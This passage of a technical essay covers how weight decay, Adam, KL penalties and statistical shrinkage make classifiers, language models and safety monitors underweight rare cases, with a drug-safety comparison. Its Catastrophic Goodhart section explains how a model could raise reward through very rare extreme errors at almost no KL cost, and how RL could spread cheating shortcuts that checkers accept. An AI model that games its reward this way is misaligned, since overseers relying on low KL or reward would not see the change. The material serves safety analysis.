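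Fang and colleagues' version of the model gives a third answer, because only the proportions of the classes matter in it. Multiplying the number of images in every class by ten changes nothing. The models disagree because Hong and Ling penalise the sum of the squared features over all images, which grows with the dataset, whereas Fang and colleagues limit an average. The average seems closer to practice, since ordinary weight decay penalises the network's weights, and a larger dataset doesn't add weights. If so, adding data at the same ratio doesn't affect whether a collapse occurs.

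### Failing without a collapse

A network can fit every rare training image and still be useless on new ones. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained a ResNet on 25,250 images from CIFAR-10, with five common classes and five rare ones, and continued long after it had fitted the training images essentially perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of new images from each class:

| Ratio | Training images per rare class | Test error, rare classes | Test error, common classes |
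|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,525 | 13.8% | 19.2% |
| 5 | about 840 | 41.1% | 11.3% |
| 10 | about 460 | 58.8% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 50 | 98.1% | 9.7% |

At a ratio of 100, the network did worse on the rare classes than random guessing, which would be wrong 90% of the time with ten classes. The error on rare classes at that ratio was lower for easier images, at 6.2% for handwritten digits and 28.6% for clothing.

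Minority collapse can't explain these errors, because a collapsed network would not have fitted the rare training images. Further down the table, classes have fewer examples to learn from and also make up a smaller share of the training data. If a class is a hundred times rarer than another, a well-calibrated model needs a hundred times as much evidence before naming it, which looks like a failure when the test set contains equal numbers of each class. Some of the 98.1% may come from using the wrong base rates. Adjusting the scores could correct that part, but not the part that comes from features that don't carry over to new images.

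The remedy Fang and colleagues tried also suggests that collapse is only part of the problem. They copied the rare training images many times, which in their model has the same effect as having more of them. On FashionMNIST, with a ratio of 1,000 and only six original images in each rare class, copying raised a VGG11's accuracy on five rare classes from 20% to 57%. A ResNet18 with three rare classes improved only from 5.5% to 8.1%. These are the best results from four copying rates, one of which was no copying, so the reported accuracy couldn't be lower than without copying. Making a thousand copies of each rare image balances the classes and should remove the collapse, but it adds no new examples and was never the best choice.

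### The case for memorising single examples

Collapse concerns whether a network can fit its rare examples. Feldman's theory concerns whether fitting them helps with new cases, and he gives an exact price for failing to do so. In the simplest version, a learner's error is at least the lowest achievable error plus

τ × (the expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong)

where τ is the expected share of the population that belongs to a group seen exactly once. In his example of 50,000 samples, mentioned earlier, there are 50,000 groups whose frequencies are inversely proportional to their rank, and τ is about 0.47/n. A group that appears once has an observed share of 1/n, so the best estimate of its true share is already shrunk by half. It is still worth fitting.

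The argument assumes that the learner has no advance information about which groups are common and can't infer a group's label from other groups, so it needs an example from that group. It also assumes that what the learner gets from that example carries over to the rest of the group, and that the label is more likely right than wrong. Feldman shows that nearest-neighbour methods, and linear classifiers with enough dimensions, can generalise from one example to the rest of its group, and he argues that deep networks probably do too.

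For dangers, the assumption about labels seems the most doubtful. A request for help with one poison may look much like a request for help with another, and a network that has learned the general pattern can recognise the new case without memorising anything. The theory applies most strongly to a danger that resembles nothing else in the training data.

Feldman also calculates how much limiting memorisation raises the error in populations of different sizes. His example has two populations, each made up of 5,000 groups, with 50,000 training examples from the first and 10,000 from the second. If seeing an example can raise the chance of labelling it correctly by no more than one half, the error rises by about 1.5 percentage points in the larger population and 3.5 in the smaller one. He suggests using different amounts of regularisation for different populations to even out these increases.

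But Feldman's own evidence suggests that ordinary regularisation often doesn't limit memorisation much. Deep networks typically fit 95–100% of their training data even when they get only 50–80% of new cases right, and he cites an experiment in which most regularisation techniques still left training accuracy nearly perfect. Clearer cases of limited memorisation come from differentially private training, which restricts how much any single example can influence the model. In one comparison he cites, private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Other work he describes found that the images private models get wrong are mostly atypical ones or outliers.

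### Which classes pay for regularisation and pruning

Regularisation can also harm classes that aren't rare. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, studied ImageNet, a large image collection whose classes are nearly equal in size. Training a ResNet-50 on randomly cropped images, a standard way to improve average accuracy, reduced its accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%. Weight decay also reduced accuracy on some classes. Evidently, a class can lose accuracy because of what its images look like.

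Pruning gives more direct evidence about rarity. It removes weights from a network to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. One common method removes the weights closest to zero, which relates it to weight decay, since weight decay pushes weights toward zero during training. Hooker and colleagues showed in 2019 that pruning can disproportionately harm some classes while overall performance stays about the same. Holste and colleagues later found that, in medical images, pruning harmed the recognition of rare diseases more than common ones, though they tested only one pruning method.

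Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested four pruning methods on two medical datasets. One has 78,506 chest X-rays for training, in 20 classes. The most common class has 44,625 images and the rarest has 88, a ratio of 507 to 1. The other has 21,532 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes, with a ratio of 54 to 1 between the most common and the rarest. They pruned two kinds of network in steps of five percentage points until they had removed 95% of the weights, and repeated everything three times, for a total of 960 configurations.

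They measured average precision, which reflects how well a model ranks images that show a condition above those that don't. For each class, they recorded how much pruning it took to reduce average precision by 20%. Common classes generally withstood more pruning than rare ones with all four methods, although the strength of this relationship varied. At 95% pruning, rarer classes had generally lost more average precision. Because average precision depends only on ranking, recalibrating the probabilities would not reverse this loss.

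Some of the pattern could be noise. One of the chest conditions has only 55 images in the test set, so its score will fluctuate between pruning levels and is likely to cross a 20% threshold early. The comparison between methods is also uneven, because Khalid and colleagues retrained the networks after pruning with SNIP and GraSP but not with the other two methods. SNIP preserved performance best overall, while removing the smallest weights worked well up to a point and then failed abruptly.

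They also examined heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced a prediction. Heavy pruning made the maps unreliable, mainly because the gradients connecting the features to particular classes collapsed, not because the features disappeared. If the predictions fail for the same reason, retraining the last layer might recover some rare classes without the network learning new features.

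## Do language models give rare text too little probability?

A language model is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, because at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Most tokens are rare, and most sentences have never been written before. Language models tend to give rare but well-formed text too little probability. Weight decay seems to be a minor cause at the strengths developers commonly use, though the evidence is limited. Reinforcement learning, which many developers use to improve a model after it has learned from text, can remove rare outputs much more strongly than weight decay does, but the penalty usually added to it helps preserve them.

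### A language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so we can't directly check whether a model's estimate is too low. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) instead used an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2, a model design from 2019, on 1.5 million sentences from web pages and treated its output as the language. They could then use this model to compute the exact probability of any sentence.

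They trained new models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 fresh ones. For each test sentence, they subtracted the logarithm of the true probability from the logarithm of the model's estimate. The models gave most sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences.

An average shortfall is unavoidable, though. Suppose a language has only two sentences, each with a probability of 50%, and a model gives them 40% and 60%. The errors in the logarithms are −0.22 and +0.18, which average −0.02. So the model underestimates on average even though its probabilities add up to 100%. In general, the average error on sampled text is

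−KL(true distribution ‖ model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another and is never negative. Every imperfect model therefore looks too low on this test, much as every forecaster does when people check only the cases that ended badly. What is informative is that the shortfall grows with rarity.

Some of that growth may come from length, because rare sentences tend to be long and errors add up over tokens. If a model underestimates log-probability by 0.1 per token, a sentence of ten tokens gets 37% of its true probability, and one of forty tokens gets 2%. But length is probably not the whole explanation, because a constant error per token should make the shortfall roughly proportional to the sentence's log-probability, and LeBrun and colleagues found a curve instead of a straight line.

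The missing probability went to garbled text. LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence (swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens), scored the 15 million results, and found that the model gave heavily garbled text too much probability. If the models were shrinking everything toward the typical, the missing probability would have gone to common sentences instead. As with add-one smoothing, things that never occur gain probability, but here it comes from rare, sensible sentences.

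After about five passes through the training data, the medium-sized GPT-2 gave its training sentences almost exactly the right probabilities, whether they were common or rare. It still gave new sentences too little probability, and the gap between common and rare ones hardly changed. The image classifiers in the last section failed in a similar way. More data helped, but the improvement had levelled off by 30 million sentences.

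However, LeBrun and colleagues did not vary a penalty, so their experiment can't show whether regularisation causes the problem. They chose the version of each model that predicted held-out text best, which usually means stopping early, and early stopping can act like a penalty. But the models underestimated fresh sentences throughout training, so stopping later would not have solved the problem.

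### Larger models and the text they write

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested much larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on real text. They compared how unpredictable a model's own writing is (its entropy) with how unpredictable human writing is to the model (its loss). The two are equal in a calibrated model. Models trained only to predict text had too much entropy, and the excess grew as their texts got longer.

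Their explanation also involves rare tokens. A model occasionally writes a token that appeared only once in its training data. It then has to continue from a context that the data barely covered, so the next tokens become less predictable too. Larger models barely reduced the error on ordinary prose. On Wikipedia articles and short stories, it fell roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so halving it would take a model about a million times larger. On programming problems the exponent was about −0.3, so a model about ten times larger would halve the error. Code has fewer rare tokens than prose, which fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only three datasets.

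Developers usually deal with the excess by cutting off the tail. Top-p sampling, for example, picks only from the most likely tokens, enough to cover perhaps 90% of the probability. Users may therefore never see a continuation even if the model gives it the right probability. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also lowers entropy. Cao and colleagues found that it made human text harder for the models to predict, and that after tuning the largest models had too little entropy instead of too much.

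### What happens when weight decay increases

Pinto and colleagues did vary weight decay. The first section gave their results for the two extremes. These are the figures for all five settings, with each token-balanced loss (the one that counts rare and common tokens equally) also converted into the typical probability, a geometric mean, that the model gave to the correct token:

| Weight decay | Average loss | Token-balanced loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
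|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 93.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 93.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 92.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 91.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 85.0% |

Most of the damage occurs at weight decay between 0.5 and 1.0, and the change at 0.1, a common setting, is tiny. Accuracy per token fell only from 98.80% with no decay to 98.71% at the strongest setting, so the models still picked the right token nearly every time, but with less confidence. This pattern is flattening rather than the minority collapse that Pinto and colleagues use to explain their results.

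The experiment also differs greatly from how developers train large models. The models had 270 million to 3 billion parameters, and the smaller dataset had 25,000 film reviews. With 10,000 training steps of 64 examples each, the models trained on every review about 26 times. Most large models train on most of their text once or a few times. After 26 passes, a low training loss largely reflects memorisation, and a penalty that reduces memorisation might not harm predictions for new text and might even improve them.

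But a weight decay of 0.1 may not be harmless in every model, because the same setting can produce very different amounts of decay. At each step, the optimiser multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Over Pinto and colleagues' run, a weight that received no other updates would shrink by about 2.5% with λ = 0.1. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured such weights in OLMoE, an open model trained on about 5 trillion tokens with the same λ, and found they had shrunk by a factor of more than 200 billion. Useful weights in a long run also get far more updates to counteract the decay, so the film-review results can't be used to predict whether this setting would harm a large model.

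### Which tokens weight decay erases

The weights that had shrunk so much in OLMoE belonged to tokens that never appeared in its training text. A model has one table of vectors for reading tokens and another for predicting them, although some models use the same table for both. If a token never appears, only weight decay changes its reading vector, shrinking it toward zero. Training still updates its prediction vector, because the model assigns some probability to every token at every step.

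Liu and colleagues examined 291 published sets of model weights. Of the 190 that kept reading and prediction vectors in separate tables, 67 (35%) had usable tokens whose reading vectors had shrunk almost to nothing. None of the 101 with a shared table did. The affected tokens included pieces of Telugu and Basque words and some Mongolian words. But in a sample of the affected tokens, 92% had prediction vectors of fairly normal size, so weight decay had not lowered the probability of writing them.

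Weight decay had made these tokens almost invisible as input. A monitor built on such a model would lack a feature for any danger expressed in them. But weight decay destroyed very little knowledge here, because without it each vector would have kept its random starting value, which the model had never learned to interpret. Liu and colleagues found none of the 251 erased tokens in a sample of 364 million tokens from OLMoE's training data, and every token that did appear had kept a vector of ordinary size. Weight decay seems to erase tokens that never occur, but not rare ones.

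Some developers exempt the reading table from weight decay anyway. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) report in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* that the developers of OLMo 2, another open model, did this while using a weight decay of 0.1 elsewhere. In the paper's experiments on small networks, applying decay to the table too raised the loss by 0.04 to 0.06. That is a rise of about 4–6% in perplexity, the usual measure of how hard text is to predict.

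Recent studies disagree about whether weight decay improves predictions overall. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that fill in hidden words in any order. They found little benefit when a model trains on its data once, but some benefit when it trains on the same data many times. *AlphaDecay* (2025) reports consistent improvements on held-out web text for ordinary left-to-right models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) report that stronger decay can make a model worse after its initial training but better after further training on a particular task. These studies all measure average performance, so they provide little evidence about rare tokens.

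### A shortfall without a penalty

The optimiser can cause a shortfall in rare tokens by itself. Pinto and colleagues used AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, but Kar shows why Adam can get rare tokens wrong even without weight decay. Training pushes a rare token's score up strongly when the token appears and down slightly at every other step. Adam divides each push by the recent size of the pushes on that score. Just after the token appears, the recent size is large, so Adam weakens the upward push. During the long gap before the next appearance, the recent size falls, so Adam amplifies the small downward pushes.

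In Kar's simplest case, where the token appears at regular intervals, its estimated probability settles at the following fraction of its true frequency:

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

Here κ is the number of steps between a token's appearances divided by the number of steps over which Adam averages the size of the pushes. When κ is 1, the model gives the token a probability that is 77% of its true frequency. When κ is 10, the figure is about 3%.

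Kar also trained a small language model on data with known probabilities, using the Adam optimiser with a short memory of 20 steps. The model typically gave rare tokens about 7% of their actual frequency. Adding weight decay of 0.1 slightly reduced this underestimate, raising the figure to about 11%. Extending Adam's memory to 1,000 steps raised it to 94%. A test of weight decay that doesn't also vary the optimiser's memory could therefore easily miss the larger cause.

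The effect is probably negligible when developers train large models from scratch, because each step includes millions of tokens, so only extremely rare tokens are absent for long. It could matter more in fine-tuning, which often uses small batches. According to Kar, nobody has yet measured it in a large model.

### The KL penalty keeps rare behaviour

Reinforcement learning for language models usually starts from a reference model, which has already learned from text. The model writes answers, a scoring program rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Many developers add a KL penalty, which makes large departures from the reference model costly. The objective is then

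average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the distribution that maximises it. If π₀(y) is the reference probability of an answer y and r(y) is its reward, raising the new probability π(y) slightly changes the objective at the rate r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. At the best distribution, that rate must be the same for every answer, or moving probability from one answer to another would improve the objective. The solution is

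π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

So the target of this shrinkage is the reference model's whole distribution, rare answers included. Say the reference model behaves in some unusual way in 0.01% of conversations, or 100 in a million, and everything else it does earns a reward of 1. The number of unusual conversations after ideal training depends on their own reward:

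| β | Unusual behaviour earns 0 | It earns 1 | It earns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 111 |
| 1 | 37 | 100 | 272 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 100 | 14,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 100 | 688,000 |

If the unusual behaviour is harmful and its reward is correctly low, a strong penalty (β = 10) preserves nearly all of it, while a weak penalty almost eliminates it. If the reward is mistakenly high, the harmful behaviour takes over under a weak penalty but not under a strong one. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a rare behaviour is a danger or a good idea, so it preserves both.

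When rewards range from 0 to 1, ideal training can't raise or lower any answer's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. This limit can keep a model from unlearning a dangerous habit. It is similar to the limit in ridge regression that kept a model from learning that a sign was dangerous.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few answers, because every answer that was possible before training keeps a non-zero probability. The ideal solution does keep these probabilities above zero, but they can be as small as 0.005 conversations in a million, which no user would be able to tell from zero.

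### The reward narrows the outputs

Nothing changes in the middle column of the table, because answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. But real models do lose rare answers that deserve the same reward as common ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites several studies of models trained on problems with checkable answers. The models became more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in many tries, sometimes even less likely than before training.

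The direction in which the penalty measures KL is part of the reason. Dropping an answer that the reference model gives 0.01% of the time raises the KL by only 0.0001, whereas the KL measured in the other direction would be infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that the usual version penalises outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, but not the loss of valid ones. The best solution still keeps the rare answer, but keeping it improves the objective so little that training may never reach that solution, especially as the answer turns up only once in 10,000 samples.

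Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the main pressure comes from maximising average reward. An answer affects the average in proportion to its probability, so training strengthens a common good answer faster than a rare one that is just as good. In their simplified model, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at the rate

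p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. If two answers are equally good and better than average, the likelier one pulls ahead.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for a question with two correct answers, each earning 1, and a wrong one that earns 0. Solving their equations for training without a penalty gives the middle column here, at the point where the wrong answer has fallen to 1%:

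| Answer | Reference model | Trained without a penalty | Best solution with a KL penalty (β = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | 10% | 98.6% | 90% |
| Rare and correct | 1% | 0.4% | 9% |
| Wrong | 89% | 1% | 1% |

Training has made the rare correct answer less likely, even though it earns the highest possible reward. With the penalty, training would have made it nine times more likely. Both models are right 99% of the time, so average reward doesn't show the difference.

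In real networks, changing the probability of one answer also affects others. But Sinha and colleagues saw the same pattern in a grid game with four equally good regions, where a standard algorithm, GRPO, settled on one region even with a bonus for variety. They accept that a KL penalty can counter the narrowing, but say that developers have to tune it carefully. They instead divide each answer's reward by its current probability, which makes final probabilities proportional to rewards. In the game, this restored all four regions. In the three-answer example, it would give the correct answers 50% each, so the rare one would survive but with a higher probability than in the reference model.

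*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that a model can narrow to a single kind of high-reward answer even with the penalty in place. This seems to contradict the formula for the best solution, but Dymetman gives a way to reconcile them for rewards of 0 or 1. As β approaches zero, the best solution becomes the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out, and every correct answer keeps its relative share. A real network may be unable to produce that distribution exactly. When β is small, a slight gain in the share of correct answers then outweighs a large loss of variety, and the network can easily make that gain by giving the same correct answer every time.

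Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, which count as correct if the first and last symbols match. His model generates each symbol from only the previous one, so it has no direct information about the first symbol when it generates the last. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat one symbol. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to just one of them. The six correct sequences with a different middle symbol got almost no probability, though they would have had about half of it in the filtered distribution. Other settings of the same model came much closer to that distribution, so the objective contributed to the loss as well as the model's limits. When Dymetman gave the model enough memory to represent the filtered distribution, training could still collapse if β was small.

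The effect of a fixed β also depends on the model. Dymetman calculates that to make 90% of answers correct under ideal training, β should be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Some developers drop the penalty.

A model that gives a narrow range of answers may still be able to produce varied ones. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models to draw random numbers from specified distributions. They then gave the models open-ended requests, such as naming a random city. The number of different first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose by a factor of 10 to 100 after fewer than 2,000 training steps. Evidently the models could already name many cities but had been giving most of them very little probability. However, some models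 got worse at arithmetic, and a wider choice of cities is weak evidence about whether a suppressed danger would return as easily.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

A KL penalty can also fail to restrain a rare behaviour that the reward wrongly favours. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply it to a reward that is the sum of an answer's true value and an error. They prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, without becoming more useful.

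Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. The trick is to seek out enormous errors and produce them very rarely. Suppose a model produces answers whose error exceeds t in a fraction 10/t of conversations, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average reward rises by at least about 10 whatever the value of t. The KL cost depends on how rare such answers were to begin with:

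| Error exceeds | Share of conversations | KL cost if the original chance was 1/t² (heavy tail) | KL cost if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00002 | 10 |

With a heavy tail, the KL needed for the same gain approaches zero as the model goes after more extreme errors, whereas with a light tail it stays near 10. In the second row, the heavy-tailed model has made a behaviour a million times more common, from 1 in 10 billion conversations to 1 in 10,000, with almost no increase in KL. Anyone who relied on a low KL to confirm that the model had barely changed would miss this.

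This proves that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can make the true value of the best solution as high as one likes if the errors and true values are independent, both have light tails, and the true values have no upper limit. They doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice.

In two open reward models, which are networks that score answers, the rewards appeared mostly light-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards also found little. Using the best sequence in 1% of conversations would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the two models were small even for 2024.

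A limit on the reward also rules out this version of the problem, since an error can't be enormous if the reward can't exceed 1. But it doesn't rule out cheating, because a harmful shortcut that a checking program accepts as correct gets the same reward as an honest answer. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, Dymetman's ideal solution removes the wrong answers and makes every accepted answer ten times more common. A shortcut that the model used to take in 100 conversations out of a million would then appear in 1,000.

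## When does shrinkage make a detector miss a rare danger?

A low probability alone makes a detector miss a danger only if the alarm rule depends on the probability's value. Shrinkage causes no extra misses if it leaves the scores in the same order and the operator sets the threshold by a false-alarm rate or a number of reviews. It can cause them if the alarm goes off at a fixed probability, if the alarm depends on the probability multiplied by the damage, or if the penalty shrinks some scores more than others and changes their order.

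### When only the order matters

If shrinkage preserves the order of the scores, operators who choose a threshold from the shrunken scores, such as the level that 1% of harmless conversations exceed, will flag the same conversations as they would have without shrinkage. This is because, if shrinkage turns each score s into g(s), a conversation's original score is above t exactly when its shrunken score is above g(t). Shrinking every coefficient by the same factor preserves the order, and so does changing only the intercept.

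*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) describes a real model that reads police crash reports and estimates the probability that each of various factors was present. Its probabilities were too high overall, averaging 4.8% when the true share was 2.7%, and too close together, with a calibration slope of 1.63. A safety office that added them up would overcount by about 80%, but these errors would not affect an office that used them to decide which reports to read first.

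However, shrinkage must preserve the order of the scores without creating ties. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested guard models, which screen the inputs and outputs of other models. One of them reasons before judging, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, because a threshold can't separate cases with the same score. That guard was overconfident, which is the opposite of shrinkage, but the lasso also creates ties when it deletes a sign.

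### Fixed probabilities

Many programs raise an alarm at a probability of 50% by default. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) describes a model that ranked users well but, at that threshold, predicted that almost nobody would seek help within a year. At a threshold of 6%, the share of users who did seek help, it caught most of them, along with many who didn't. Shrinkage may not be the cause, since even a perfectly calibrated model might give very few people a probability above 50% when the base rate is 6%.

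In the second version of the million conversations, the strong sign appears in 4 conversations, 2 of them dangerous, and the common sign in 10,000, 60 of them dangerous. A ridge penalty with λ = 1 lowered the strong sign's estimate from 50% to 0.03% and the common sign's from 0.60% to 0.55%, for reasons explained earlier. This is what several alarm rules would catch, if the observed shares are the true ones:

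| Alarm rule | Dangerous conversations caught, no penalty | Caught with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 1% | 2 (of 4 flagged) | 0 (none flagged) |
| Probability above 0.01% | 62 (of 10,004 flagged) | 62 (of 10,004 flagged) |
| The 10,000 highest scores | 62 | 60 |
| The 100 highest scores | 2.6 on average | 0.6 on average |

At a threshold of 1%, the penalty silences the detector completely. At 0.01% it makes no difference, because 0.03% is still high enough.

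The last two rows show the effect of order. The common sign now outranks the strong one, and its 10,000 conversations use up the whole review budget. With only 100 reviews, the loss is proportionally much larger because the four best conversations to review are no longer at the top. Setting the threshold by false-alarm rate wouldn't reliably help. A rate of 1% leaves room for both signs, because 0.994% of harmless conversations show one or the other, but a rate of 0.5% doesn't.

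In the original version, 20 of the 40 conversations with the strong sign were dangerous. The order stayed the same and the estimate fell only to 28%, so a threshold of 10% still catches those conversations but a threshold of 30% misses them.

As described earlier, rescaling the features can keep ridge from changing the order. But Larsson and Wallin show that rescaling can't remove the effect of rarity for the elastic net, which adds the ridge and lasso penalties together. The analyst has to adjust the penalty on each feature instead.

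### Multiplying by the damage

An operator who wants to minimise total cost should review a conversation if

probability of danger × damage if missed > cost of a review

Say a review costs $5 and a missed danger does $10,000 of damage. A review is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 0.05%. Reviewing a conversation with the strong sign prevents $5,000 of damage on average, but after shrinkage the estimate is only about $3, so nobody reviews these conversations.

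If the damage differs between conversations, even shrinkage that preserves the order of the probabilities can change the order of the products of probability and damage. In the original version, the penalty lowers the strong sign's probability from 50% to 28% and the weak sign's from 0.020% to 0.019%. Suppose a danger with the weak sign is 2,000 times as harmful as one with the strong sign. The strong sign's conversations then rank first without the penalty, at 0.5 to 0.4, but second with it, at 0.28 to 0.38.

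A large damage figure can also make up for a shrunken estimate when signs are ranked by expected damage. If the dangers behind the strong sign, whose estimate is 0.03%, do $1 million of damage each and all the others do $10,000, the expected damage per conversation is about $330 for the strong sign and $55 for the common one. The strong sign is then back at the top of the list. But the model still underestimates the total damage. It correctly predicts 100 dangerous conversations, but it predicts that they will do $1 million of damage when they would do about $3 million. Anyone using the model to set a prevention budget would spend too little.

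### Why designers accept shrinkage

When dangers are rare, even a good detector raises many false alarms for each real one. In a million conversations, 100 of them dangerous, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 90 hits and about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, would be below 1%. Reviewing the false alarms at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

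Better recall hardly improves precision. A monitor that caught all 100 would have a precision of 1.0% instead of 0.9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8%. A second monitor that checked the first one's alarms, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would leave 81 hits and about 100 false alarms. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because a harmless conversation that triggers one will often trigger the other.

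Shrinkage cuts false alarms by discounting coincidences. In an earlier example, about 400 irrelevant signs each appeared in four conversations, one of which happened to be dangerous. Without a penalty, each sign gets a probability of 25%. Over the next million conversations, these signs would appear about 1,600 times, nearly always in harmless conversations, and a threshold of 1% would flag every one. It would also flag about four conversations with the strong sign. With λ = 1, the same threshold flags none of these conversations, which removes roughly 1,600 false alarms but misses two dangerous conversations. That is worthwhile in a spam filter, but terrible when a missed danger could kill thousands of people.

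### Shrinkage in drug safety

Drug regulators have decades of experience with this bargain. Doctors, patients and companies send them reports of suspected side effects, and software searches the reports for pairs of a drug and an event that occur together unusually often. The reports don't reveal how many people took a drug without trouble, so the software calculates an expected number from the reports themselves:

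expected = reports naming the drug × reports naming the event / all reports

If 1,000 of a million reports name the drug and 100 name the event, the expected number with both is 0.1. Suppose there are three. The raw ratio of observed to expected is 30. *Updated Insights on Cardiac and Vascular Risks of Proton Pump Inhibitors*, a study of a class of stomach medicines, uses a common shrunken version to reduce false signals:

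(observed + ½) / (expected + ½)

For three reports against 0.1 expected, this gives 3.5/0.6, or 5.8. The shrinkage is toward 1, which means no association, and it fades as the counts grow:

| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 20.3 |
| 300 | 10 | 30 | 28.6 |
| 60 | 6 | 10 | 9.3 |

The second row has three times the raw ratio of the last row but a lower shrunken ratio, so shrinkage changes the order here too. With k reports, the shrunken ratio can't exceed 2k + 1, however small the expected number is. This limit resembles the earlier one on how far ridge regression can raise the odds, but the limit here rises much more slowly as examples accumulate.

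Small counts deserve distrust because chance alone can produce high ratios. If a database contained a million unrelated pairs with 0.1 expected reports each, about 95,000 would have at least one report by chance, and therefore a raw ratio of 10 or more. About 155 would have at least three reports.

Whether the software raises a signal also depends on the threshold, which usually applies to the lower limit of an interval around the ratio. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* lists typical rules for two shrunken measures. The information component (IC) is the logarithm of the shrunken ratio, and it gives a signal when its lower limit is above 0, which corresponds to a ratio above 1. The other measure comes from the gamma Poisson shrinker (GPS), which uses the whole database to estimate how much to shrink. It gives a signal when its lower limit is above 2.

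When 0.1 reports are expected, a standard calculation gives a lower limit of 1.4 for the ratio with the added halves if three reports arrive, which is enough for a signal under the first rule. If two arrive, the limit is 0.7. Even if the expected number were practically zero, the limit for two reports would be only 0.83, so two reports can never trigger that rule.

### Raw and shrunken measures compared

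*Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine* gives the usual view that raw ratios are sensitive but prone to false positives in small samples, and that shrinking them reduces false positives but may delay detection of a signal.

Hochberg, Hauben and colleagues (2009) measured the first half of this trade-off in *An Evaluation of Three Signal-Detection Algorithms*. They ran three methods on the US Food and Drug Administration's 2002 to 2005 reports for 35 drugs, and looked for outside evidence for each signal in prescribing information, journals and regulators' announcements. They didn't count side effects already known when the drug was approved. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is a raw measure that compares an event's share of a drug's reports with its share of other drugs' reports.

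| Method | Signals | With outside support | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS (shrunken) | 763 | 89 | 11.7% |
| Urn model | 1,562 | 175 | 11.2% |
| PRR (raw) | 3,616 | 296 | 8.2% |

GPS gave far fewer unsupported signals, but it missed at least 207 of the 296 supported ones that PRR found. Moving from GPS to PRR produces about 14 extra signals for each extra supported one, which doesn't seem excessive if the side effect is serious. However, "supported" included events with minimal evidence that the drug was the cause. The methods also had different thresholds, and Hochberg and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gap.

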